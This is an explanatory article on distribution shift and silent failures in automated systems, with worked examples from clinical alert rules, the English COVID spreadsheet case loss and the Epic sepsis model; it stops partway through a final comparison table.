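# Distribution shift and missing feedback channels in human-assisted automated systems

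## What a human-assisted automated system is and how it can fail silently

A human-assisted automated system does the main analysis of a case, while people prepare its inputs, handle its exceptions or check its outputs. Hospitals use such systems to read scans, insurers to sort claims, and public offices to screen applications. The system's operators are the nurses, clerks and reviewers who work with it day to day. Its maintainers are the people who can change its rules, its model or its data connections, and they may work for a different company from the operators.

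The arrangement works well enough while incoming cases resemble those the developers used to build and test the system. When the cases differ, sometimes only slightly, the error rate can rise while every screen still looks normal. How long the fault lasts depends largely on whether operators get any sign that an answer may be unreliable, and on whether an operator who spots a wrong answer can report it to someone able to fix the cause.

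### One case, from capture to outcome

Clinics in Thailand have used a learned model to help screen people with diabetes for eye damage. In such a clinic, a nurse photographs the back of the patient's eye, and software crops and rescales the photograph and attaches the patient's details. A model trained on earlier photographs then grades the image for signs of disease. In a claims office, a hand-written rule might do this step instead. The nurse or a doctor either accepts the grade or sets it aside, which is called an override. Someone then refers the patient to a specialist or sends her home until the next screening. A specialist may later examine the eye and record what was there. A correct answer established independently of the system, like this one, is the ground truth for the case, though some cases never get one.

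| Stage | In the eye clinic | Channel that belongs there |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | A nurse takes the photograph | Warning: the image is too dark to grade |
| Preparation | Software crops it and attaches the record | Warning: a field is missing or has an unfamiliar format |
| Analysis | A model or rule produces a grade | Warning: the grade is doubtful, or the system gives none and passes the case to a person |
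| Check | A nurse or doctor accepts or overrides the grade | Correction: the override and the reason for it go to the maintainers |
| Action | The clinic refers the patient or sends her home | Correction: a specialist reports a needless referral |
| Outcome | Someone records the examination result | Correction: the result goes back, matched to the original grade |

A warning channel is any route by which the system alerts operators that an input or output may be unreliable. Warnings are most useful early, because a nurse can retake a dark photograph while the patient is still in the chair but can do little about it a week later. A correction channel is any route by which an operator's objection or correction reaches the system or its maintainers and can change how the system behaves. An override alone is not a correction channel, because a nurse who sets aside a bad grade helps one patient,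 but the next patient photographed in the same dim room will get the same bad grade.

A system can log an error without warning anyone who could act on it. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) follows one production system, built around a language-model agent, through 22 incidents. It lists at least 28 occasions when an error signal existed somewhere in the system but never reached a person in a form they could act on. New occasions kept appearing at a roughly constant rate even as defences accumulated. The evidence comes from a single system, and the count is loose because one incident could supply several occasions.

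### Distribution shift

Let X be the input that reaches the system and Y the correct answer. In the clinic, X is the photograph with its accompanying data and Y is the true state of the eye. The cases that developers used to build and test the system follow a joint distribution P(X,Y), which gives the frequency of every combination of input and correct answer. The cases that arrive in use follow a joint distribution Q(X,Y). A distribution shift occurs when Q(X,Y) ≠ P(X,Y).

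A joint distribution splits into factors in two ways:

P(X,Y) = P(Y|X) P(X) = P(X|Y) P(Y)

Here P(Y|X) means the probability of an answer given the input, and P(X|Y) the probability of an input given the answer. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a study of software that predicts students' performance, sorts shifts by the factor that changes while its partner stays fixed:

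- **Covariate shift:** Q(X) ≠ P(X), but Q(Y|X) = P(Y|X). Developers train a vision model on daytime pictures and its users run it at night, an example from *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025).
- **Label shift:** Q(Y) ≠ P(Y), but Q(X|Y) = P(X|Y). A disease becomes rarer, while the people who have it look the same as before.
- **Concept shift, or concept drift:** Q(Y|X) ≠ P(Y|X), but Q(X) = P(X). Two newspapers receive the same articles and disagree about which are local news, because they serve different towns; *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives this case.

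Under covariate shift, the correct answer for each photograph stays the same, but the model makes mistakes because its developers had few similar photographs to train it on. Under concept shift, the correct answers themselves change, so even a model that was perfect at release becomes wrong on some cases. Comparing new inputs with old ones won't reveal the problem, because the inputs have not changed.

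Real deployments rarely fit just one of these categories. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* describes how all three shifts could occur when a bedside system with training data from a Boston hospital moves to a planned second site. The second site may receive sicker heart patients, who have higher levels of a blood marker. Its rate of emergencies is unknown in advance. If its doctors intervene earlier, patients with the same readings will deteriorate less often. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) considers a mixture of covariate and label shift because critics found the pure forms too narrow for common tasks. Some assumption about how the data have shifted is still mathematically necessary, because without one nobody can meaningfully predict the correct answers in the new data.

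In a human-assisted system, part of the shift comes from the people. The nurse, the lamp and the habit of typing a date in a certain order all help produce X, so a clinic can cause a shift by hiring a new nurse. *Validation is not enough* makes the wider point that developers usually validate clinical software on past records, but the software then becomes tied to workflows, documentation practices and information systems that keep changing.

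Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) observe in *Failing Loudly* that distributions shift constantly in practice and that the changes are often benign. A shift is harmful when it raises the system's error rate or cost beyond an agreed limit, so the choice of limit matters. Suppose, with invented figures, that the model catches 90% of diseased eyes and clears 90% of healthy ones. In a town where 10% of eyes are diseased, half of its positive grades are correct. In a town where 1% are diseased, with everything else equal, only about 8% are correct. The overall error rate is 10% in both towns, so this label shift would not breach a clinic's limit on total errors, but it could breach a limit on the share of referrals that are needless.

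### Why ordinary monitoring does not notice

In a silent failure, the system keeps producing normal-looking output and no deployed check reports a problem. Operations teams often watch their systems closely, but they mostly check whether the service responds, by counting crashes and error codes and timing the replies. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, reproduce a typical monitor from Microsoft, which raises a high-severity incident when more than 4% of calls fail within 60 minutes. A wrong grade that arrives promptly counts as a successful call under this monitor, and on the web it carries the status code 200, which means "OK".

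*FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of faults in the infrastructure that serves language models, makes its main division between loud and silent failures. Loud failures produce a signal that standard monitoring detects, so engineers fix them. Silent failures pass every health check but fail at the task itself, so they persist. The catalogue supports this contrast with only three loud entries and two silent ones, which illustrate a plausible mechanism but don't measure it.

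Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They separate operational monitoring, which checks whether the system maintains consistent service, from functionality monitoring, which checks whether it still works as intended. Functionality monitoring is harder because somebody needs the right answer to know whether the system's answer was right. Rao and colleagues list missing ground truth among the main barriers that practitioners and the literature report. In the eye clinic, a timer can measure the system's response time, but a specialist has to examine eyes to measure its correctness.

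Conventional software catches some bad inputs by accident. For example, a function that expects a number will usually stop with an error if it receives a word. A learned model offers much less of this protection because it will produce a grade from almost any array of numbers in the right shape, even one that encodes a photograph of the ceiling. Rabanser and colleagues wrote that machine-learning systems tend to "fail silently" where one would hope for warnings, and that the software around the models rarely checked incoming data for signs of a shift.

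*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei and colleagues, describes a model that is trained on one distribution and deployed on another, with plenty of correct answers available during training and few or none afterwards. The paper sets two goals. The model should often perform well on the new distribution, and there should be a way to tell when it performs badly, so that it can fall back on cautious actions or ask for human input. Its example is a speech recogniser trained on clean recordings, which performs very poorly on noisy speech, often with high confidence. A medical classifier could similarly assign such high confidence to a wrong diagnosis that nobody would flag the case for human review. A warning system that relies on the model's own confidence can therefore miss the very errors it was installed to catch.

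*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* also points out that many remedies assume covariate shift, which means assuming that the link from input to correct answer has held steady. Nobody can test that assumption from the inputs alone. The clinic can compare this month's photographs with last year's, but someone has to examine the eyes to find out whether the link between photograph and disease has changed. If it has, a safeguard built on the assumption may fail as silently as the model does.

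### Missing checks and missing information

A maintainer could detect some silent failures by adding an obvious check, but no analysis of the available data would reveal others. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) formalizes this distinction. Let s be the state of a failing system, M the set of measurements its owners have deployed, and A the larger set of all measurements that could be built from the signals the system gives off. Define δ(s, M) as 1 if at least one measurement in M falls outside its normal range, and 0 otherwise. When δ(s, M) = 0, the deployed checks do not detect the failure, which Bajaj calls evaluation blindness.

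- **Incidental blindness:** δ(s, M) = 0 but δ(s, A) = 1. A suitable check exists and nobody has deployed it.
- **Structural blindness:** δ(s, A) = 0. No function of the available signals separates the failing system from a healthy one.

In the clinic, a dim room would be a case of incidental blindness if a simple measure of image brightness, written in a few lines of code, could expose it. If specialists instead revise the threshold at which they call an eye diseased, the photographs and grades look the same as before, and revealing the error requires a new source of ground truth, namely fresh judgements from specialists. Bajaj judges that most of the failures in deployed systems that she filed under model drift, integration and evaluation were incidental. If she is right, that is encouraging, because incidental failures are easier to fix.

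The distinction between the two is less sharp than the symbols make it look. Bajaj's example of structural blindness is a bug in a widely used library for training language models, where the code used an average in place of a ratio that it should have computed separately for each word fragment. Training curves looked healthy, and a contributor found the error by comparing the code with a published specification. But Bajaj also says that auditing the individual ratios could reveal the bug, and those ratios are surely a signal that the training run could supply. Whether a failure counts as structural therefore depends on which signals one treats as available.

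### How many known failures were silent

Bajaj also collected incidents from court documents, regulatory filings, company post-mortems, academic papers and the press. She classed 19 of the 36 that readers can verify (53%) as silent, meaning that no alert fired and the failure surfaced through an audit, a manual review or a user's complaint. One case is Horizon, the British Post Office's accounting system. It reported false discrepancies that led to the wrongful prosecution of more than 700 sub-postmasters, while auditors took its figures as ground truth. None of the four infrastructure failures in the set was silent, as expected, since such faults trip error-rate alarms.

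The figure should be treated with caution because it comes from a small sample in a preprint by an independent researcher, Bajaj. She labelled the incidents herself, and a second rater checked the class of failure for 20 of them, but not whether they were silent. Five of the 19 silent incidents are failures of the evaluation machinery itself, a class that is silent by definition. Without those five, 14 of 31 incidents were silent, or about 45%. (The abstract instead describes operational failures as silent by definition, but the verifiable set contains none.) Bajaj is reassured that the share hardly changes, to 52%, when she adds 14 composite incidents, but these cannot corroborate the figure because she constructed them herself from anonymised patterns.

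Selection bias is the larger problem. Faults that trigger an alarm and are fixed quickly seldom end in court, so public records probably over-represent failures that went unnoticed for a long time. They also omit every failure that nobody has noticed yet. These two biases have opposite effects, and we cannot tell which is stronger. The count is also not limited to distribution shift. It includes, for instance, a lawyer's brief with citations fabricated by ChatGPT.

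Chen and colleagues studied Microsoft's internal incident records, which do not depend on press coverage. From June 2020 to February 2024, people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents in the company's generative-AI cloud services, compared with 13.7% in its other cloud services. Part of the gap may be due to the generative-AI services being newer, since 45.9% of them were still in development or preview. In a smaller set of high-severity incidents, 14.5% involved invalid output that the service returned without any error. A human report is only a rough indicator of a silent failure, because an engineer may notice a crash before the monitor does, and the data cover only one company's services. The records also include only failures that someone eventually noticed, so they cannot establish an upper limit on the share that stay silent.

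## How a changed code or format disables a rule without an error

Some hospital software uses short, hand-written rules to remind doctors about overdue tests. These rules contain no learned model, so when one fails, an investigator can read it, look at the data that reached it and work out exactly what happened. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) analyzes four faults in this way, all in the reminders, or alerts, at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. An alert "fires" when every condition in its rule is true for the patient whose chart a clinician has open.

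### Two alerts that stopped firing

Amiodarone, a drug for irregular heart rhythms, commonly disturbs the thyroid gland, so the hospital wanted patients on it to have a thyroid test every year. The rule triggered the alert if a patient had taken amiodarone for at least a year and the record showed no thyroid test within the last year. The software identified the drug by an internal code, 40. In November 2009 the code changed to 7099, and nobody updated the rule.

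The first condition was now false for any patient whose record carried the new code. This raised no error, because "false" is also the correct result for everyone who doesn't take amiodarone. In the previous section's terms, this was a covariate shift, because the patients needed the same tests as before and only the code for their drug had changed.

The effect was slow to appear. Patients already on the drug kept code 40 in their records, so the alert still fired for them. New patients got code 7099, but the alert would not have fired in their first year of treatment anyway. After that year, the number of alerts fell gradually as patients with the old code stopped taking the drug and patients with the new code replaced them. In February 2013, Adam Wright was demonstrating the record system and used this alert as an example. It failed to appear for several test patients who should have triggered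 it, and staff corrected the rule the next day. Over more than three years, the alert had fired 23,519 times, about 70% of the expected 33,293, so anyone who checked briefly would have seen it firing and concluded that it worked.

Wright's team then plotted the daily firings of all 201 active alerts and looked for unusual patterns. The alert that stood out should have recommended a blood lead test for children aged 23 to 29 months with no result from the past six months. Massachusetts law requires regular lead testing. The alert's firings slowed abruptly in 2009, stopped, and resumed in 2011. The matching alerts for children aged one, three and four continued as usual.

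The cause was hard to find because the log in which engineers were supposed to note every edit showed no change to this rule since 2006. A little-known automatic log did show edits, but a bug made it impossible to recover their order and dates. The team had old backup tapes restored and found two extra clauses in the rule, one about the patient's gender and one about smoking. Neither had any values filled in, and the software treated a clause without values as false, so the rule could never be true. An engineer may have opened this rule by mistake while meaning to edit another. Any testing would then have covered the other rule, since the hospital did not routinely retest rules that nobody intended to change. Wright and colleagues estimate that 176,708 alerts went missing over 850 days, about 208 a day.

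These figures count alerts, and one patient can account for several because the software generates a new alert each time another user opens the chart. The number of patients affected was smaller, and the investigators did not establish how many went without a test.

### How the team estimated the missing alerts

To say how many alerts are missing, one needs to know how many a working rule would have produced. The team took each alert's daily count from before and after the fault and fitted a linear model to it, which can be written as

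E(t) = a + b·t + c·w(t)

Here E(t) is the expected number of firings on day t, and w(t) is 1 at weekends and 0 on weekdays. The term b·t accounts for the gradual growth in alerts over the years, and c accounts for the drop at weekends. Adding up E(t) minus the actual count over the days of the fault gives the number of missing alerts, or surplus alerts if the sum is negative.

The method assumes that normal growth would have run in a straight line through the gap. That assumption is mild over a few weeks but stronger over three years, when the number of patients on amiodarone could have changed for other reasons. The estimates also have no error ranges. The finding for the lead alert depends much less on the model, because the alert stopped firing completely and later resumed. Someone also has to mark where the fault began and ended before the model can be used. *Using statistical anomaly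 detection models to find clinical decision support malfunctions* (Ray, McEvoy and colleagues, 2018) tested six statistical models for finding such faults.

### Two faults that produced too many alerts

The third fault came with a software upgrade that the hospital considered low-risk. A programmer had added a command to stop variables in one piece of code from clashing with variables of the same name elsewhere, and nobody expected it to affect the alerts. After the upgrade, alerts of many kinds fired for the wrong patients, often several times over. Alerts in the chart of a healthy two-month-old boy recommended a mammogram, a Pap smear and a cholesterol test. Across the system, alerts fired 1,240,017 times, compared with the 380,835 that the model predicted. Many users reported the problem immediately, and the hospital fixed it within days.

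The fourth fault concerned an alert that recommends aspirin or another antiplatelet drug, which hinders clotting, to patients with coronary artery disease who are not already taking one. The rule relied on a separate service to identify the drugs in that class. After someone restarted the service's server, a database problem made it report that the class was empty. Every patient with the disease then appeared untreated, and the alert fired 94,343 times in 19 days, against an expected 24,751. Complaints again came in almost at once, but the staff took most of those 19 days to trace the cause to a system outside their own.

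Doctors can recognize a wrong alert when they read it, since any doctor can see that a baby boy doesn't need a mammogram. When an alert fails to appear, the chart looks the same as one for a patient who needs no test. To notice the missing alert, a doctor would have to know already that the test was due, and the alert was meant to help doctors who had not remembered. The missing alerts are also spread across many doctors, so two hundred a day across all of a hospital's clinics may mean only one or two for each doctor. The two faults here that stopped alerts lasted for years, while the two that produced wrong alerts lasted less than three weeks, though four cases are too few to establish a general pattern.

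### Why similar faults can be silent or noisy

In both the amiodarone and antiplatelet faults, a rule failed to recognise a drug that the patient was taking. The amiodarone alert disappeared because its rule fired only if it found the drug. The antiplatelet rule fired unless it found the drug, so its alert appeared for patients who were already taking an antiplatelet.

A rule can also match cases it should exclude. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine faults from several medical centres that used commercial record systems. In most of them, the people who built a drug list had chosen drugs by ingredient without allowing for the different ways a patient can take them. One alert called for monitoring the level of cyclosporine in the body for both capsules and eye drops. Doctors must monitor this level when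 patients take the capsules, which suppress the immune system after a transplant, but the eye drops treat dry eyes and barely enter the bloodstream.

| | Rule fires when it finds a listed drug | Rule stays quiet when it finds a listed drug |
|---|---|---|
| **List lacks a drug it should contain** | Missing alerts: amiodarone under its new code | False alerts: antiplatelet drugs after the restart |
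| **List contains a drug it should not** | False alerts: cyclosporine eye drops | Missing alerts: varenicline nasal spray |

Varenicline is a pill that helps people stop smoking. One organisation had an alert that suggested treatment for smokers who were not receiving any, and its list of treatments included every product containing varenicline. In 2021 the US Food and Drug Administration approved a varenicline nasal spray for dry eyes. When the spray entered the drug database, the software automatically added it to the list, so smokers who used it for their eyes no longer triggered the alert, even though nobody had changed the rule. Testing the rule at release against every drug in the database would not have revealed the problem, because the spray did not yet exist. Similarly, at several organisations, eye drops containing timolol, a glaucoma treatment, suppressed alerts that recommend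 drugs of the same family to heart patients.

Clinicians exposed three of the four false alerts in the series by typing complaints when they overrode them ("cyclosporine is eye drops!"). One of the investigators found the varenicline fault after he saw a Facebook advertisement for the nasal spray and checked his own organisation's lists. He and his colleagues drew the nine cases from faults they had already encountered, so the series shows that the problem occurs at different organisations but not how often.

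### How common such faults are

Evidence from elsewhere suggests that these faults were not peculiar to Brigham and Women's, which had built its own record system, whereas most American hospitals buy theirs. Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues, in *Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record*, examined five years of firings from 226 alert rules in a purchased system and identified 21 candidate anomalies. Wright, Ai and colleagues (2018), in *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, found similar patterns across organisations and record systems, and updates to codes were among the causes.

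The 2016 study by Wright and colleagues also included a survey sent to a mailing list for chief medical information officers, the doctors who oversee a hospital's clinical software. Of the 29 who replied, 27 had experienced at least one malfunction, and 19 experienced them at least once a year. Eighteen named changes to codes or data fields as a contributing factor, and 18 named record-system upgrades. Only two were very confident that their procedures would prevent or detect every malfunction before it reached users, and none was totally confident.

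The survey cannot establish a national malfunction rate. The investigators call the sample nonrepresentative, and officers who had experienced a malfunction may have been more willing to respond. The survey also covers only faults that someone had found. Twenty-four respondents had learned of malfunctions from users, compared with nine through ongoing testing and six through performance reports. If users mostly report false alerts, as at Brigham and Women's, those numbers partly reflect which faults people notice, and the survey probably undercounts missing alerts.

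### A spreadsheet that ran out of rows

A file format can remove cases before any rule runs. In autumn 2020, laboratories sent positive COVID-19 results to Public Health England as plain text files. According to The Conversation's *Why you should never use Excel to count coronavirus cases*, the agency then loaded these files into Excel templates before sending the data to a central system. That system supplied data for the published case counts and to the contact tracers, who asked infected people whom they had met and advised those contacts to isolate.

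The agency's developers had chosen an old Excel format, XLS, which holds at most 65,536 rows, while the current format holds more than a million. BBC News reported in *Excel* (2020) that each test result took up several rows, so a template was full at about 1,400 cases. That works out at roughly 46 rows a case, which is more than "several", so one of the figures may be imprecise. The transfer left off any cases beyond the limit, so the process worked while files were small and began to lose cases as infections rose.

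Public Health England's *PHE statement on delayed reporting of COVID-19 cases* (2020) reports that 15,841 cases between 25 September and 2 October were missing from the daily totals, most of them from the last few days. Patients all received their results as normal, so nothing looked wrong to them. The daily totals also looked plausible. They averaged 4,853 in the week before the discovery, then jumped to 10,436 on 3 October and 21,140 on 4 October as the agency added the missing cases.

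A smaller loss can last much longer. The agency's successor, the UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA), found that about 600 cases from May to December 2024 had not reached its recording system because an automated transfer failed after a network outage. Staff began adding them only in the week of 30 December, according to UKHSA's *Retrospective COVID-19 cases added* (2025).

### How much harm the lost cases did

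Fetzer and Graeber (2020), in *Does Contact Tracing Work?*, estimated the harm by comparing districts. The government had not published where the lost cases lived, so they inferred it from successive editions of the official data. For each of 315 English districts, they looked at positive samples taken on each day d from 20 to 27 September:

M(i) = Σ [final count(i,d) − count known on 2 October(i,d)]

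Here M(i) is the inferred number of late cases in district i, and the final count comes from data published in mid-November. About 95% of positive results normally appear within five days of the sample, so they attributed the gap to the spreadsheet. The total came to 7,242 cases. They then fitted a model of this form:

y(i,t) = α(i) + γ(t) + θ·Post(t)·M(i) + controls + error

y(i,t) is the number of new infections in district i on day t. α(i) accounts for lasting differences between districts, and γ(t) accounts for changes that affected the whole country. Post(t) is 1 once the loss had begun and 0 before. Both y and M are relative to population, so θ is the number of extra daily infections associated with each late case. The estimate is causal only if infections in districts that lost many cases would otherwise have followed the same course as in the rest.

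Their main estimate of θ was 0.6, or about 25 extra infections per late case over six weeks. Across several versions of the analysis, the total ranged from 126,836 to 185,188 extra infections and from 1,521 to 2,049 extra deaths, though the main model's figure for deaths was higher, at 2,433. They found no sign that badly affected districts had been on a different path beforehand, and the result held when they paired each district with a similar one. They still advise against taking the totals at face value, because infections cross district borders and do not grow in proportion to their causes. A later version, *Measuring the scientific effectiveness of contact tracing* (2021), reports that prompt tracing was associated with 63% fewer subsequent infections and 66% fewer deaths than tracing that began late.

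Fetzer and Graeber regard their totals as conservative because they could identify only 7,242 of the lost cases, fewer than half. But if the districts that lost many of these cases also lost many of the others, their totals would already include the harm from both groups, all of it attributed to the 7,242.

Findlater, Pierotti and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the impact on health outcomes of an event*, had the actual list of lost records, which they put at 15,861. They compared 15,285 of these people with 43,742 others who tested positive at about the same time. They also followed the contacts each person had named, and the contacts of those who became infected. Contact tracing for the lost cases finished three days later on average. The delay should have mattered most for the second set of contacts, because someone who has not heard of an exposure may go on to infect others. Among second-set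 contacts outside the household, 7.9% became infected in the delayed group and 5.9% in the other. The difference disappeared when the researchers included household contacts, who made up the majority. They found no significant difference in hospital admissions or deaths, though there were too few deaths to rule out a small difference in mortality.

An excess of two percentage points among the 1,388 second-step contacts outside the household comes to about 28 infections. Unnamed contacts and later infections in the chain would add to that, but the total would have to be more than four thousand times larger to reach 125,000. But Fetzer and Graeber found that the backlog slowed tracing across the country for weeks, and a comparison of two groups cannot reveal harm that both suffered. Some of the researchers on the 2023 study also worked for UKHSA, the successor to the agency that made the error.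 Still, the study's direct evidence makes the larger estimate look doubtful. The spreadsheet error delayed tracing for nearly 16,000 cases, but the number of deaths it caused remains unsettled.

### The same fault in a learned model

Software usually converts a record into features, the numbers that a learned model takes as input. Developers may write this conversion twice, once to process years of archived records for training and once to handle live records one at a time. Training-serving skew is a mismatch between the two versions.

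Let r be a raw record, f(r) the features computed from it for training, and g(r) the features computed from it in use. Skew occurs when f(r) ≠ g(r) for some of the records that arrive. The model's input distribution then shifts even if the patients have not changed, because the model now receives g(r) instead of f(r).

Suppose a hospital replaces the amiodarone rule with a model that estimates the risk of thyroid disease. One feature, z, is 1 if the patient takes amiodarone and 0 otherwise. With invented figures, and leaving out all other features, the model is

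risk = 1 / (1 + e^(3 − 2z))

This gives about 27% for a patient on the drug and 5% for anyone else, and the hospital tests everyone above 10%. The analysts who prepared the training data knew about both codes and set z to 1 for either. The live software checks only for code 40. A patient with code 7099 therefore gets z = 0 and a predicted risk of 5%, and nobody orders the test. The software raises no error because 0 is a valid value for z and 5% is a valid risk.

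The mistake is also hard to spot in the model's average predicted risk. If one patient in twenty takes amiodarone and all of them have the new code, that average falls from 5.9% to 4.7%, which staff could easily attribute to a healthier month. The same thing can happen if the archive stores a dose in milligrams and the live system sends micrograms, or if analysts filled gaps in the training data with an average and the live software fills them with zero.

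Testing before release can miss the fault. Developers commonly hold back part of the archive to test the finished model, and those records go through the same conversion as the training data. The test then measures how well the model works on f(r), while patients get answers based on g(r). A maintainer can expose the difference without ground truth by running the same records through both conversions and comparing the results, so the blindness is incidental in Bajaj's terms.

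A repair can also create the mismatch. Analysts might train a model with a drug list that wrongly includes eye drops, so the model adjusts to the flawed list. If a maintainer later corrects the list only in the live software, the model's estimates may get worse even though the feature is now more accurate.

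## How learned models go wrong on changed inputs and still give an answer

A learned model can go wrong even when every input field reaches it intact. If the patients, equipment or staff habits differ from those that produced the training data, the model still returns an answer in the usual format, often with the usual confidence. The increase in its error rate depends on which unfamiliar cases arrive and how badly it handles each kind. Under some conditions, a maintainer can calculate this increase in advance.

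### Error in use as a weighted average

Let p(x) be the share of test cases with input x, and q(x) the share of cases with that input in use. Let e(x) be the probability that the model's answer to x is wrong in the test data, and e′(x) the same probability in use. Both error rates are then averages:

error in testing = Σ p(x) · e(x)

error in use = Σ q(x) · e′(x)

Under covariate shift the link between input and correct answer holds steady, so e′(x) = e(x). Multiplying and dividing each term by p(x) gives

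error in use = Σ p(x) · [q(x)/p(x)] · e(x)

The error on the new inputs is the old error with each test case reweighted by q(x)/p(x), the ratio of how common that kind of case is now to how common it was in the old test data. A kind of case that has become ten times as common therefore counts ten times as much. The maintainer can calculate this from the old test results and a count of the inputs now arriving, without new correct answers.

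Suppose, with invented figures, that a model is right on 96% of images from scanner A and 70% of images from scanner B. When 95% of images come from A, its overall accuracy is 0.95 × 96% + 0.05 × 70% = 94.7%. If the hospital buys more of scanner B and the mix becomes even, accuracy falls to 83%. Each image's weight is its scanner's new share of images divided by its old share, which is 0.50/0.95, or about 0.53, for A and 0.50/0.05, or 10, for B. The new error rate is therefore 0.95 × 0.53 × 4% + 0.05 × 10 × 30%, or about 17%. The model was just as weak on scanner B before the mix changed, but that weakness added only 1.5 points to the error rate because few images came from B.

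Large weights also make the forecast more sensitive to chance. In a test of 1,000 images, only 50 would come from scanner B, and the model would get about 15 of them wrong. If it happened to get only 10 wrong, the forecast accuracy for the even mix would be 88% instead of 83%.

The weights fail when new inputs are of a kind absent from the training data. If the hospital buys a new scanner, C, then p(x) is zero for its images and the ratio q(x)/p(x) is undefined. The training and test data include no such images, so they can't show whether the model's accuracy on them is, say, 96% or 40%. In practice, the weights are usable only for groups of cases, such as all images from one scanner, because almost no two images are identical. Someone has to identify the relevant group before calculating the weights.

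### When the disease becomes rarer

The calculation is different under label shift, such as when a disease becomes rarer. Sensitivity, s, is the share of diseased patients whom the model flags, and specificity, c, is the share of healthy patients whom it clears. If π is the share of patients with the disease (its prevalence), the share of positive results that are correct is

PPV = s·π / [s·π + (1 − c)·(1 − π)]

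PPV, or positive predictive value, is the share of positive results that are correct. In the earlier example of two towns, sensitivity and specificity were both 90%, and PPV was 50% at a prevalence of 10%. At a prevalence of 2%, of every 1,000 patients, the same model would flag 18 of the 20 who have the disease and 98 of the 980 who don't, so its PPV would be only about 16%.

A nurse who learned to trust positive results in the higher-prevalence clinic would be wrong to trust them as much in the lower-prevalence one. The formula assumes that sensitivity and specificity are the same in both clinics, but they often differ between clinics, as the sepsis data below illustrate.

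### Incidental cues

A model can score well on a test by using a feature that accompanies the correct answer in the training data but has no lasting connection with it. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a model for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn around the lesions they judged cancerous, so ink in the photograph was good evidence of cancer. The ink may even have carried information that the rest of the image lacked, because a doctor can feel a lesion or ask the patient how fast it has grown.

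A model that relies on ink marks scores well on held-back photographs from the same clinics, since those contain ink too. In use, the model sees lesions before anyone has marked them, because it is meant to help with the diagnosis. An unmarked lesion in the training data was probably harmless, because a doctor had looked at it and chosen not to mark it, but in use it may be one that no doctor has judged yet. The relationship between input and correct answer has therefore changed, which breaks the covariate-shift assumption, so reweighting the old errors would underestimate the model's error in use.

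### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment improves the odds of survival. Epic Systems, which sells record software to hospitals, released a model in 2018 that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) published what they described as the model's first independent evaluation, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*.

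The study tested Epic's sepsis model on the records of 27,697 adults who had 38,455 stays at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, or 7%, by a definition that combined federal surveillance criteria with diagnostic codes and signs of organ damage. The main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The model's AUC was 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's own documents and other reports that involved the company.

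At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model raised alerts in 6,971 hospital stays (18%) but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 septic patients (67%). About 12% of the alerted patients had sepsis. The model flagged 183 septic patients who had not received antibiotics in time, the patients an alert could have helped, which is about one for every 38 alerted stays.

In Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, Epic argued that the researchers had skipped the tuning that should precede real use. It said their low threshold would suit a rapid-response team that wanted to catch as many cases as possible, while a higher one would spare ward doctors and nurses many false alarms. Epic also denied that the model was secret, saying that customers could see its full formula. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model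 is lacking in predictive power* adds that, according to Epic, the model would probably have caught the 183 patients in real use.

The point about the 183 patients is fair, but the one about the threshold is weaker. Raising the threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the model would have missed more septic patients than the 67% it already missed. The AUC would still have been 0.63, because it doesn't depend on the threshold.

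Much of the gap between the AUC of 0.63 and Epic's figures seems to come from different definitions of a correct prediction. Karandeep Singh, who co-wrote the study, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Singh and his colleagues used clinical criteria and excluded scores from after the intervention. He accepts that Epic's analysis was correct under its own definition. The fall in AUC does not cleanly measure distribution shift, because the hospital, the definition of sepsis and the timing all changed at once.

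The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later study of 77,000 adults, in which the model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when the researchers counted predictions from the whole hospital stay. The figure fell to 62% for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% for those made before anyone had ordered a blood culture, a test for infection in the blood. The researchers suspect that some of the model's inputs reflect the clinicians' own suspicions, much as the ink did. For example, a patient on antibiotics gets a high score, but the doctor who prescribed them already suspects an infection.

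Another possible explanation is that sepsis is harder to recognise early, so any model would do worse on early data. The second version of Epic's model provides a partial test.

### Evaluations of the later version

Epic released the second version in 2022. It uses a different kind of model, and hospitals can adjust it to their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 emergency visits and hospital stays at four American health systems that had all made this adjustment. Both versions scored the same patients, so the comparison is fairer than one between separate studies.

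In the preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026), Tuttle, Maas and colleagues tested the second version without local adjustment on 31,951 stays at three hospitals around Boston. Clinicians there could not see the scores, so the alerts could not have influenced whom they treated.

| Study | Version and method | AUC | Share of alerts that were correct |
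|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues, 2021 | Version 1, one health system, per stay | 0.63 | 12% |
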